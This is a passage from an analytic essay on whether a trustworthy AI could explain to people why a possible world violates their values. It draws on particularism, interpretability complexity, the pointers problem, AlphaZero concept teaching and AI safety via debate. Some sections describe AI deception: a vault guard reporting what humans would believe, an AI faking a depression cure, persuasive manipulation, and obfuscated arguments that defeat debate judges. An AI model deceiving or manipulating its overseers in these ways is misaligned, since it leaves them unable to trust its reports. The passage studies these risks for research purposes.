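Particularists have several replies to the argument about learning. Jonathan Dancy appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people learn most concepts from typical examples rather than from a feature that all the examples share. People recognise a robin as a bird more quickly than they recognise a penguin as one. Tsu also reports Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it was fairly short and clear, in which case somebody should have been able to write it down by now. Nobody has managed this even for "game".

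John McDowell argues that the things a moral word applies to may share no feature that anyone could state in non-moral terms. People group them by how they respond to them, and can apply the word to new cases because they share a way of life, including a sense of what is funny, outrageous or forgivable. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his even older parents. A Chinese observer might see this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several times, notice everything the performances had in common, and still not know why anyone would call it that.

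These replies show that people might be able to apply a moral concept that has no short definition in neutral terms. That would be a serious problem for someone trying to write human values into a computer program as a list of physical conditions, but much less of one for A, because its listeners already have the concepts. If A says, "They humiliate one another for amusement," it can rely on its listeners' ability to recognise humiliation without defining humiliation or describing how that ability works. Listeners would be in the position of Tsu's foreigner only if the value depended on a way of life quite unlike their own.

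Particularism even helps A in one respect. Particularists deny that general principles determine whether an action is wrong, but they think the relevant features of the particular case do. A could name those features without claiming that they would matter in the same way in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that many particularists think a consideration can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. The fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive.

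This does make strict witnesses harder to find. To prove that a feature of W makes W bad, A would have to show that nothing else in W cancels or outweighs it. Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it", so the principle that lying is wrong means that if an action is a lie, and that's it, the action is wrong. The clause is true when no other moral principle overrides this one, given the facts. For a whole world, "that's it" is a claim about everything in it. "Someone is being tortured there" may therefore fail as a strict witness for anyone who thinks enough happiness elsewhere could make up for the torture. A can still give the torture as the reason W is bad, but the listener has to take on trust A's claim that nothing in W makes up for it.

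A more radical particularist might say that reasons combine into a verdict in a way that no finite description could capture. A could then list every reason for and against W but might be unable to explain why, taken together, they made W terrible. Selim Berker has argued that particularists are committed to this view and that it leaves them with no coherent idea of a reason. It is hard to say what "counting against" W means if reasons don't combine in some intelligible way. If he is right, anyone who thinks there are reasons against W should expect that somebody could describe how those reasons combine, though perhaps not briefly.

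Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge go further, arguing that someone with practical wisdom, who can judge reliably in a full range of new situations, must be sensitive to a finite number of considerations that affect one another in regular ways. Some critics reply that moral wisdom may be a wide-ranging skill that fails in completely unfamiliar circumstances. Hellworlds may be that unfamiliar. If human moral judgement fails there, A might have no verdict to explain until some value-fixing procedure extended people's values to the new case. The extended values might be harder to explain than the values people already have.

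### How hard it is to find a short explanation

Even if a short explanation exists, somebody has to find it. Computer scientists have studied this problem for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses a classifier to accept or reject papers. An author might learn that the program rejected her paper because it was over ten pages long and used a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are enough for rejection whatever else the paper contains, so together they form a "sufficient reason", another name for a certificate.

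The paper is about how hard it is to decide whether a verdict has a sufficient reason of at most a given size. This is easy for a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. One can rank the features by how much they contributed to the verdict and check whether the top few are enough. For a decision tree, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the tree grows. This is surprising because decision trees have a reputation for being easy to understand. Anyone can read off the answers that led to a verdict, but it may be very hard to work out which of them were unnecessary. For a neural network, the problem belongs to a class that most researchers believe is harder still.

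These results are about how hard explanations are to find, and do not show that neural networks have longer explanations than perceptrons. The majority rule is a perceptron that gives every feature the same weight, so finding its smallest witness is trivial, but that witness still contains 500,001 features. A network's verdict might have a sufficient reason of only three features that nobody could find. A might likewise know that W is terrible without being able to find the short explanation that exists. Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, because these limits apply to any computer if the usual assumptions behind them are correct.

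The listener may also struggle to confirm that an explanation is complete. Barceló and colleagues show that checking a proposed sufficient reason is easy for perceptrons and decision trees, but not for neural networks. A single case that fits the stated facts but gets a different verdict refutes the proposed reason, so confirming it requires ruling out every such case. If human values are more like a neural network than a short list of rules, a person might hear a strict witness against W and be unable to tell that it was strict. She could still find it convincing, because she can object to torture without considering every world that fits the description.

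All of these results concern the hardest cases, which may be rare. The paper acknowledges this and does not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of how well humans can understand something.

Explanations become much easier to find if they only have to be nearly sufficient. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) credits Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin with the idea of using certificates to explain the verdicts of models whose inner workings are hidden. The three researchers found in experiments and a user study that short, approximate certificates were effective. But their search method came with no guarantees. Blanc, Lange and Tan point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) that it can return almost all of the features even when two would be enough on average.

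An exact certificate can be much longer than an approximate one. Suppose W is a world of 1,000 features whose first feature has failed, and that every world with this failure is bad except those that differ from W in exactly one feature. The exceptions are so rare that anyone told that the first feature has failed can be practically certain that the world is bad. But an exact certificate that W is bad must list all 1,000 features, because omitting any one would fail to rule out the world that differs from W only in that feature. Blanc and colleagues note cases like this, in which one feature predicts the verdict with 99 percent reliability but an exact certificate needs every feature.

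They define an approximate certificate as a set of an input's features such that a random input sharing them gets a different verdict with at most a chosen probability. Their algorithm finds such certificates for most inputs. The number of features it returns depends on the average certificate length, the chosen error rate, and the share of inputs for which it may fail, but not on the total number of features. The algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that imitates the classifier. The full tree may be far too large to build, so the algorithm constructs only the questions it needs for the given input.

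Finding the smallest approximate certificate for every input is extremely hard. Blanc and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that, on standard assumptions, no efficient method can even approximate its size in general. Their algorithm avoids this obstacle because it is allowed to fail on a small share of inputs and guarantees only that its certificates are short compared with the average.

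For ordinary classifiers, that is a reasonable tradeoff. It is less reassuring for a hellworld, because the guarantee assumes random inputs, and someone may have designed the hellworld. If A could explain 99.9 percent of bad worlds, someone who wanted an unexplainable one would search the remaining 0.1 percent. A designer could also exploit an approximate explanation by filling a good world with features that nearly always indicate a bad one, or a bad world with features that nearly always indicate a good one.

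If people's values give every bad world a short witness, a designer can't find a bad world without one. In the example of the 1,000 people, the designer would have to leave at least one person with no source of happiness to make the world bad. A could point to that person however the designer arranged the other 999,000 features.

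## Missing concepts, and explanations that change the listener's values

A chess commentator can sum up a position by saying that White controls the dark squares. A strong player learns a lot from this, but a beginner learns almost nothing. Similarly, A could have a short, true explanation of what is wrong with W that its listeners lack the concepts to understand. It could try to teach them those concepts. But education sometimes changes what people care about, in which case the listeners would be judging W by values they didn't have when they asked.

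### Caring about things that may not exist

*The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, explains how such a gap can arise. Demski's article of the same name comments on this post. People care about the world itself, not only their impressions of it. A woman whose brother went missing ten years ago wants him to be living happily somewhere, even if she will never find out. Yet she can express that wish only in terms of her own model of the world, which contains things like people and happiness. Nobody observes happiness directly. She would have to infer it from what she saw and heard, which makes it what statisticians call a latent variable.

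An AI's model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds to what a person cares about. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. He wants this to be true, not merely to believe it, but ghosts do not exist. An AI that used his model of the world would make false predictions, but his wish might not mean anything in the AI's own, more accurate model. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, a person's concepts refer to.

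Wentworth considers an AI that acts on human values, whereas A only has to explain a violation of them. But A must first translate the listener's values into its own model to tell that W violates them, and then translate its findings into her terms. A mistake in the first translation could give her the wrong verdict. If only the second fails, A has the right verdict but no good way to explain it.

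Useful concepts can also break down. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong and the host, Daniel Filan, discuss concepts that "splintered" when physicists replaced an old theory. Armstrong mentions energy and inertial mass, which made sense only in a Newtonian universe and broke down when the speed of light turned out to be the same however one measured it. Physicists kept both words but revised the definitions, and they could test the theories that contained them by experiment.

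A might have to revise the concept of a person in the same way if minds in W could merge and divide. Suppose two friends merge into one mind every night and separate every morning, each taking some of the other's memories. Whether anybody dies depends on how one extends the ordinary concept of a person, and A could not learn from any experiment which extension its listener ought to accept. It could still describe the nightly merging and tell her that the answer depends on how the concept is extended.

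### Depression from both sides

Demski gives the more realistic example of depression, which people talk about as if it were a single hidden condition that causes a patient's symptoms. Many psychologists instead think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. For example, a man who sleeps badly may be too tired to see his friends, become lonely and hopeless, and then sleep even worse. The standard American diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms, including either low mood or loss of interest, so 227 combinations of symptoms count as depression.

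Suppose people want to eliminate depression but cannot hold this network of causes in their minds. Their AI understands every link in the network but has no concept of depression.

The AI could mistakenly target the nearest thing in its own model, which is people's belief that depression still exists, and try to convince them that it had cured depression. It could also make the mistake of adopting their crude model and treat patients badly as a result. Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski points out that there may be no good translation, and in that case would want the AI to fail gracefully rather than act on the best of several bad translations.

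The people the AI is helping can judge it without understanding its model. They can watch what happens to patients and inspect the AI's design for signs that it is trying to fool them. They need to believe that the AI's estimates of depression follow the truth. Agreement with their own estimates is not enough, because the AI could achieve that by deceiving them.

Demski argues that people can reasonably come to trust the AI's estimates more than their own. He compares it to meeting a practising psychiatrist with a philosophy degree and a doctorate in research psychology, who has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust her to judge how depressed someone was, even if they couldn't understand her theory. They would still be using their own standards, because they decide what counts as a more accurate way to track what they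 care about.

This supports the summarisability thesis. If A has earned that kind of trust, it can tell people that "almost everyone in W is severely depressed". That is an object-level account in words they already understand, even if A's own model contains only the network, and they can have good reason to believe it without being able to check it.

However, neither "depressed" nor "not depressed" would be accurate if people in W felt utterly hopeless but slept well, worked hard and loved their food, a combination that never occurs on Earth. It would be more informative for A to say that they had the hopelessness of depression without the exhaustion. This works because people already have names for these symptoms, but it would fail if W had split a familiar condition into parts that nobody had ever needed to distinguish.

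*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center published in December 2021, treats translation as a training problem. Its example is an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. Thieves might fool the camera so that the diamond appears to be there when the AI's own model indicates it is gone. The trainers want the AI to tell them what it knows. But they can only reward answers that look right to them, so an AI that predicts what a human watching the camera would believe can earn the same reward as one that translates its own knowledge.

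Armstrong's thought experiment avoids this difficulty by assuming that A is honest, but it leaves open whether a good translation always exists.

### Teaching people a machine's concepts

When no existing word fits, A can try to teach a new concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn such concepts from a machine. They took concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any human by training only on games against itself.

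To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and rates some above others. The researchers assumed that a concept often explains the difference in rating, and that it corresponds to a direction in the numbers AlphaZero's neural network computes for a position. For each concept, they looked for a direction that used as few of those numbers as possible, and along which every position in the higher-rated continuation scored higher than the positions at the same step of the lower-rated ones. They only used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, both far stronger than any human, chose different moves.

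They then discarded more than 98 percent of the candidate concepts in two steps. To check that a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. To check that a concept was new to humans, they compared how well they could reconstruct it from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and from the same number in human games, and kept it only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was better. This removed 27.1 percent of the remainder.

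Four leading grandmasters tried to learn the concepts that survived. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and finally chose moves in new positions. Schut and colleagues report that all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves. Been Kim, one of the researchers, says in a talk about the study, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), that there were also concepts none of the four learned.

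The grandmasters received no explanation in words. Kim says the researchers gave them only AlphaZero's moves, to avoid the known failures of explanation methods, and relied on the players to work out the connection. In one position, AlphaZero gave up its queen for two less valuable pieces. Human players normally do this only for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but AlphaZero did it to dominate the board over the long term. The players called its ideas clever, unnatural and hard to spot.

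The study shows that people can learn some concepts that a machine discovered and humans had missed. It provides little evidence of how many such concepts are teachable, because the researchers selected ones that another AI could learn from examples, although they also rejected some candidates for other reasons, such as applying to only one position. A hostile designer would choose faults that involve unteachable concepts.

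The results are also hard to extend from chess to values. Every grandmaster already wanted to win, so the new concepts only gave them better ways to do it, and players can test a plan by playing it out. If A taught people a new concept of harm and they began to call W harmful, no such test would show whether they had learned to see something bad or only to agree with A. The study measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable measure of learning only because AlphaZero is known to be much better at chess than the grandmasters. Choosing the right moves also falls short of what Hills means by understanding, since a player might find them without being able to say why they were right.

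Another approach is to invent words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper, argues that people and machines need new words for the concepts they do not share. As a demonstration, it adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains the model so that the word controls how long its answers are. This shows that a new word can pick out something in a machine, but because people already have a concept of length, it does not show that a new word can teach them an unfamiliar idea.

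Kim's talk has an example closer to values, the Korean idea of *jeong*. Kim describes it as an attachment somewhere between liking and loving that is never romantic and always takes time to grow. Kim says listeners would have to learn a great deal about Korean culture to understand it properly. Still, this short description is enough for a partial account. If A said, "People in W are kind to each other, but nobody stays near anyone long enough for *jeong* to develop," a listener who had just learned the word would know roughly what was missing. She might think of an old neighbour and recognise the lack of *jeong* as a reason against W.

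She can compare it with an attachment of the same kind that she has felt but had no name for. A word for an attachment that no human could feel would be harder to teach. Teaching can also be slow. According to Kim, coaches of players at this level may spend weeks, months or even years on one new idea.

### The ten-year lecture

In his counting argument, Armstrong called the descriptions that leave people's values intact a "much smaller" set than descriptions in general. John Maxwell commented on the post to ask what evidence supported this. Armstrong replied by asking whether Maxwell could imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without his values changing, at least somewhat in reaction to the content.

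Ten years of almost anything will change a person, so the example does not show that the lecture's content caused the change. A fair test would compare people who heard ten years of lectures about W with similar people who heard ten years of lectures about geology. The example does make it plausible that most very long descriptions change people's values. Suppose each hour of explanation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fundamentally changing what someone values. After ten years at eight hours a day, or 29,200 hours, she has only about a 5 percent chance of having avoided such a change, compared with 99.99 percent after a one-hour explanation.

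The premise counts mainly against full descriptions, because a partial account is short. But length is not the only thing that matters. A single sentence can change someone's life, and a short account may depend on a concept that takes years to learn. The listener would then need the ten-year lecture to understand it.

Kaj Sotala suggested that the lecture would mainly affect instrumental values (what people want as a means to something else) rather than terminal values (what they want for its own sake). For example, a woman who learns that a charity wastes its money will stop valuing the charity but still want to help the people it was meant to serve. If A affected its listeners only in this way, there would be little to worry about, because they would be applying the same terminal values to better information.

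Armstrong answered that in many areas people have no terminal values until somebody presents them with a problem. They then develop some, often because of how that person phrased the problem, and stick to them. He gave the example of Soviet and American journalists visiting each other's countries.

The example comes from a 1948 survey experiment in the United States that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported on. Interviewers asked whether the country should let communist reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it, and whether a communist country such as Russia should let American reporters do the same. About 36 percent of people said yes to the question about communist reporters when it came first, and about 73 percent did when it came second. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect in the same direction, with 55 percent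 saying yes when the question came first and 75 percent when it came second.

The usual explanation is fairness. Most Americans wanted their own reporters to have access to Russia, and anyone who had just said so would find it awkward to refuse communist reporters the same access to America. People who were asked about communist reporters first were more likely to think about communism.

This is good evidence that the order of two short questions can decide what people say about a political issue. It is weaker evidence that the questions gave people new terminal values. Many of them probably cared about both fairness and the communist threat all along, and the order affected which one came to mind. That would fit Sotala's view as well as Armstrong's. The surveys also could not show whether people stuck to their answers, because no one was asked again later.

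Even a weaker conclusion causes trouble for A. Suppose a listener has never thought about whether people should lose the capacity for grief. She may decide that the treatment in W is a mercy if A first describes widows who cannot get out of bed, but monstrous if A first describes a funeral where nobody is sad. Everything A says is true in both cases. If her view depends on which description comes first, A may be creating the value it claims to report when it tells her that W violates her values.

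People can check for this as Hyman and Sheatsley did, by dividing the listeners at random and having A present the same facts to each half in a different order. If both halves condemn W, the order is not the reason. If the halves disagree, either the listeners are making mistakes that more thought would correct, or their values do not yet settle the matter. The check does not require anyone to trust A, but it covers only the orders and wordings that somebody thinks to try, and it cannot detect a change that every version of the explanation would produce.

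Demski's version of the ghost example shows how a true explanation could unsettle someone's values altogether. He imagines a person who, like almost everyone he knows, tries to keep his ancestors' ghosts happy. This is how the person justifies being honest, working hard and not murdering his relatives. When he discovers that there are no ghosts, he might keep all of these values and drop the explanation. He might instead give up everything he had justified by ghosts and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or he might try to work out which values he would have come to hold anyway, and keep those. He doesn't trust himself to choose well, and wants help thinking it through before anyone treats his first reaction as his real view.

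Suppose he asks A what is wrong with W. If A says that his ancestors would be ashamed of W, it uses his concepts but encourages a false belief. If A starts by telling him that no ancestors are watching, he may no longer know what he values by the time it gets to W. A might do best to avoid mentioning ghosts and say that people in W betray their own families, since he would object to that under most ways he might revise his values. It could tell him separately that the ghosts don't exist, and give him enough time to recover.

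### Deciding whether to listen

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices that people cannot make by imagining the outcome. Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. A person cannot know what being a vampire is like until she is one, and becoming one will change what she cares about. Her friends who have become vampires all say it is wonderful and she should join them, but they are judging by vampire preferences. Paul thinks that ordinary choices, such as whether to have a first child, can have the same structure.

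The usual advice for making a decision is to imagine each outcome, judge how much one would value it, and choose the best. Paul argues that this fails here because the person can't imagine the outcome accurately and doesn't know whether to use her current preferences or the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

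Learning what is wrong with W may be a choice of this kind. Suppose that understanding the fault requires a course lasting several years, and A says that everyone who completes it comes to regard W as an abomination. The graduates are delighted that they took the course, and their recommendation is some evidence in its favour, but the inhabitants of the world without grief would recommend their treatment just as warmly. Someone deciding whether to enrol cannot tell from the graduates' enthusiasm alone whether the course showed them a fault in W or changed their values.

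A can help by describing the change before anyone agrees to it. It could say, "The course will make you care about the privacy of your thoughts much more than you do now, mostly by showing you what happens when people lose it." This is a provenance account of the value the graduates use to condemn W. The prospective student can then use her existing preferences about how her values should change. If she approves of learning from examples but not from constant repetition, she can ask which method the course uses. She can decide whether to take the course without imagining how she will feel at the end.

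She can also refuse the course and still reject W. She knows that people she respects came to hate W through a process she considers legitimate, which is some evidence that W violates her values. But she gives up the chance to see the fault for herself. Paul's problem therefore makes recognised accounts harder to obtain than provenance accounts. The problem is most serious if the change cannot be described beforehand either, because people would then have to consent to the course without knowing what sort of people it would make them.

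### Explanation and manipulation

All of this relies on A to explain things without steering its listeners. In *How much can value learning be disentangled?* (2019), Armstrong argues that nobody can draw a clean line between explaining and steering. A speaker who is more intelligent than his listener and completely on her side will do the same things as a clever manipulator. He will simplify, leave out details that don't matter and some that arguably do, emphasise whatever helps her understand his position, and play down whatever would confuse her.

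A manipulator can tell someone the whole truth and still steer her by choosing the order of the facts, so truthfulness doesn't distinguish explanation from manipulation. Armstrong says the only remaining difference seems to be whether she understands the situation better at the end, and that measuring understanding is "very subtle". An AI that aims to improve her understanding is also trying to produce a particular state in her mind, which is what people fear about a manipulator.

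A commenter objected that teachers do this too. A teacher teaching fractions is trying to produce a state of mind in the children, but nobody would call that manipulation, and teachers seem able to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some groups, particularly religious ones, regard secular education as indoctrination. He concluded that people have to use some of their values to distinguish teaching from manipulation, not that the distinction is meaningless. He thought that in practice better understanding tends to make people more individualist and less respectful of traditional practices. He mostly favoured those changes, but could see why others would object.

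The objection about teachers is somewhat persuasive for simple facts. Two people with opposite values can agree on whether a child understands fractions by setting her a problem and checking her answer. Another commenter suggested testing understanding similarly, through prediction, so people could test whether A's explanation of W helped them predict what happens there. But a listener can get better at predicting some things and worse at choosing.

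A third commenter gave a numerical example of this. Someone believes that two slot machines pay an average of 1 and 2 coins, when in fact they pay 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both, but she correctly prefers the second. An informant shows her a large number of genuine results from the second machine only, and her estimate for it falls to about 2/3, the correct value. Since she still thinks the first machine pays 1, she switches to it and earns less on average. Everything she learned was true, and her picture of the machines is more accurate than before. The commenter thought that an informant who did this on purpose would be manipulating her.

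This informant would count as trustworthy in Armstrong's sense, which is a weakness in his definition. Suppose people are choosing between W and another world, and are too optimistic about both. An AI that gave a true and informative account of everything wrong with W, but said nothing about the other world, could lead them to choose the other world even if it is worse. To rule this out, A must improve their understanding of what matters to the choice, and A needs some knowledge of their values to decide what matters.

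The same applies to any short account, which must leave out nearly everything. If A has one minute to describe the world without grief, it has to decide whether to mention that the treatment ended a great deal of misery, that nobody's death is a loss to anyone, or that people there are slightly better at chess. Everyone will agree to leave out the chess, but whether the other two facts are equally important is close to the question the listener is trying to answer. If A gives both facts the same time, it has still judged that they deserve equal attention, and it can't avoid that judgement by following a rule about accuracy or length.

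Trustworthiness therefore depends partly on alignment. An AI that knew everything about W and nothing about human values could not give a trustworthy summary, however honest it was. This does not refute the summarisability thesis, since Armstrong assumes that A is aligned as well as trustworthy. But it does undermine the plan of achieving alignment by first building a trustworthy AI, then having it explain possible worlds to people and inferring their values from their responses. The AI would already need to know a good deal about their values to choose what to tell them.

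How much the AI needs to know about people's values depends on the case. Under any values that people actually hold, a visitor who wants to know what a prison is like should hear about the cells. Armstrong finds no boundary between explanation and manipulation, but he similarly concedes that explanation differs from extreme manipulation, so people could ban certain practices outright. They could also make the AI's values as close to their own as possible, which would give it less reason to manipulate them. Armstrong later wrote that he thought "explanation" could be defined, but was not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" could be.

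Others in the discussion were more hopeful. One said that Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions of manipulation fail, and that a good definition might still exist. Another said that people should try to specify what a good explanation is instead of trying to ban every kind of manipulation, just as in computer security it is usually safer to list what a program may do than what it may not. A later post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, says that it would be nice to define manipulation in a way that would survive a change in the AI's concepts.

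### What listeners can notice for themselves

An experiment with current AI systems suggests that people often can't notice manipulation when it happens to them, so they may not be able to rely on noticing it if nobody can define it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

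The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more the more persuasive they were. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further still. Among people who opposed the policy at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

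AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made AI write at roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. These limits also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

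The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

Unlike A, these systems had instructions to persuade, but the findings still suggest how listeners might respond to A. After an explanation of W, people may feel that they have learned a great deal and that the speaker was honest, but they would quite likely feel the same if much of it had been false. A recognised account is therefore weak evidence that A is trustworthy. People need other evidence, such as checks on A's claims by people or systems that had no part in the conversation.

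The results are more encouraging for short accounts. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, an AI that has to make its case against W in a few sentences loses most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. It could still do harm, since debaters working at human speed also changed people's minds. But people could limit any AI to a brief statement and take as long as they liked to examine it.

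The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the main experiments. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So 14 minutes of intensive argument did not usually change people's views on a policy for long, let alone their fundamental values. This fits the idea that a ten-year lecture is far more dangerous than a short account, although the study did not test repeated conversations.

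People might vote on whether to create W straight after the explanation, when its effect on them is strongest. They could protect themselves by waiting several months before voting. But they might forget a true explanation as readily as a false one, so they would need to reread it before deciding.

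## Knowing that something is wrong without being able to show it

When avturchin compared unexplainable hellworlds to Gödel's theorem, he counted an explanation as a type of proof. But Gödel's theorem limits what people can prove, not what they can state. For each formal system that his theorem covers, Gödel showed how to write a sentence that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of it. The sentence is finite and uses only the system's own language. A mathematician can explain what it means and, if she accepts that the system is consistent, see that it is true.

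Some unprovable truths are fairly easy to explain. Goodstein's theorem is that every sequence of whole numbers built by a certain simple rule eventually falls to zero, although most of these sequences first grow to an enormous size. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove this. Mathematicians prove it with stronger axioms about infinite sets, so one method of proof may establish a truth that another cannot.

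The claim that W is a hellworld could be unprovable in the same way. Suppose everyone in W is in pain until a machine finds a counterexample to some mathematical conjecture, after which they are happy forever. If the conjecture is true but unprovable, the pain never ends, but A cannot prove this and may not know it. A can still tell people, "Everyone there suffers until a search succeeds, and it may never succeed." So Gödel's theorem could leave A unsure whether W is a hellworld, but A could still say what would make it one.

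Avturchin gave another example in the thread under Armstrong's post. He knows that some works of art are bad, but he can't explain why in formal language. This is closer to the difficulty A might face, because he lacks a statement as well as a proof. But the summarisability thesis doesn't require formal language, and "the characters all talk like the author" is an adequate partial explanation of why a novel is bad.

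### Claims that need an opponent

If A says that W contains a suffering mind, it can show that mind to a doubtful listener. It can't do this for "Nobody in W is ever free," because even if it shows her a million people who are not free, the next person might be free.

A second AI that argues for W can help the listener judge A's claim. Suppose it tries to refute the claim by presenting a woman who chose her own career, and A replies that the authorities had made every other career unbearable for her. The second AI can dispute this, but if it switches to another example, it concedes that the first one failed. The listener has to judge only one life. If an opponent that knows W thoroughly and badly wants to win can find no better example, the listener has good evidence about everyone else.

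In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which said the most useful true things. One wins only if the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the researchers say people would have to test for each kind of question.

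"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches, because a good debater follows the one line of argument that decides the matter. The complete case for an answer includes every possible objection and reply, which could be far too much for anyone to read, but the judge follows only one path through it.

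Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much this can add. They model the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, the judge can answer only questions in the class P. If one AI can send it a message to check, it can answer questions in NP, which are those whose "yes" answers have short proofs that the judge can check. If a second AI can reply, the judge can answer questions of the form "Is there a statement x that survives every reply y?" Each further turn allows the question to contain one more "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question and both AIs play perfectly, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory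 and unlimited time.

The proof even covers some questions that have no short witness, such as exactly how many prime numbers are below some huge number. The same method works for the odd-number rule, under which a world is bad if an odd number of its features have failed. To prove in a single message that W is bad, A would have to list all trillion features. In a debate, A can instead claim that the first half of the list contains an odd number of failures and the second half an even number. If W is actually good, at least one of these claims is false, and the opponent picks a false one. A then has to divide that half the same way. After 40 rounds only one feature is left, and the judge looks at it.

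So a short debate can easily show that a world is bad even when no single readable message could. But this assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies. It also assumes that the judge can answer the last question correctly, which is reasonable if the question is whether a certain door is locked. If the debate about W comes down to whether a life without grief is a loss, there may be no smaller question that settles it. Debate is therefore more useful for showing people what happens in W than for showing them why it matters.

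The judge also has to be able to trust the evidence the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that two people can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody ever uncovers the coin. In their own experiment, two AIs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a program that had to identify it. This avoided the problem because the debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

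### When nobody can find the mistake

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of debate with human debaters and judges, many on physics questions. At first the dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous. The researchers dealt with ambiguity by allowing cross-examination. With AI debaters, each side could question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate, and the copy would not know which part of the argument was now in dispute. A debater who planned to decide later what a statement meant would risk giving inconsistent answers.

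"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem it leaves unsolved. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a few fatal errors, without knowing where they are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain an error, but can't find it either.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Computers can quickly test whether a number of this size is prime, and RSA-2048 is not. A dishonest debater claiming that it is prime picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false. She can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. If she says only that the argument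 contains an error somewhere, the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof.

This trick probably wouldn't fool a judge for long, because she could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. The physics debates worried Barnes and Christiano more. They thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, and saw no way to distinguish these from honest arguments. The honest arguments were also long, and one had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

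The judge can fall back on checking steps at random, but this works only for some arguments. Suppose an argument has a million steps and a single error would ruin it. If the judge checks 1,000 steps, she has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the error. If instead the conclusion could fail only when at least 1 percent of the steps were wrong, the same 1,000 checks would give her a 99.996 percent chance of finding an error in a failed argument.

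This removes much of the advantage that a long debate seemed to have over a single message. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have only polynomial computing power, people can trust only the conclusions in a class called MA. These are the claims that someone can support with one message, which the judge then checks with the help of random choices.

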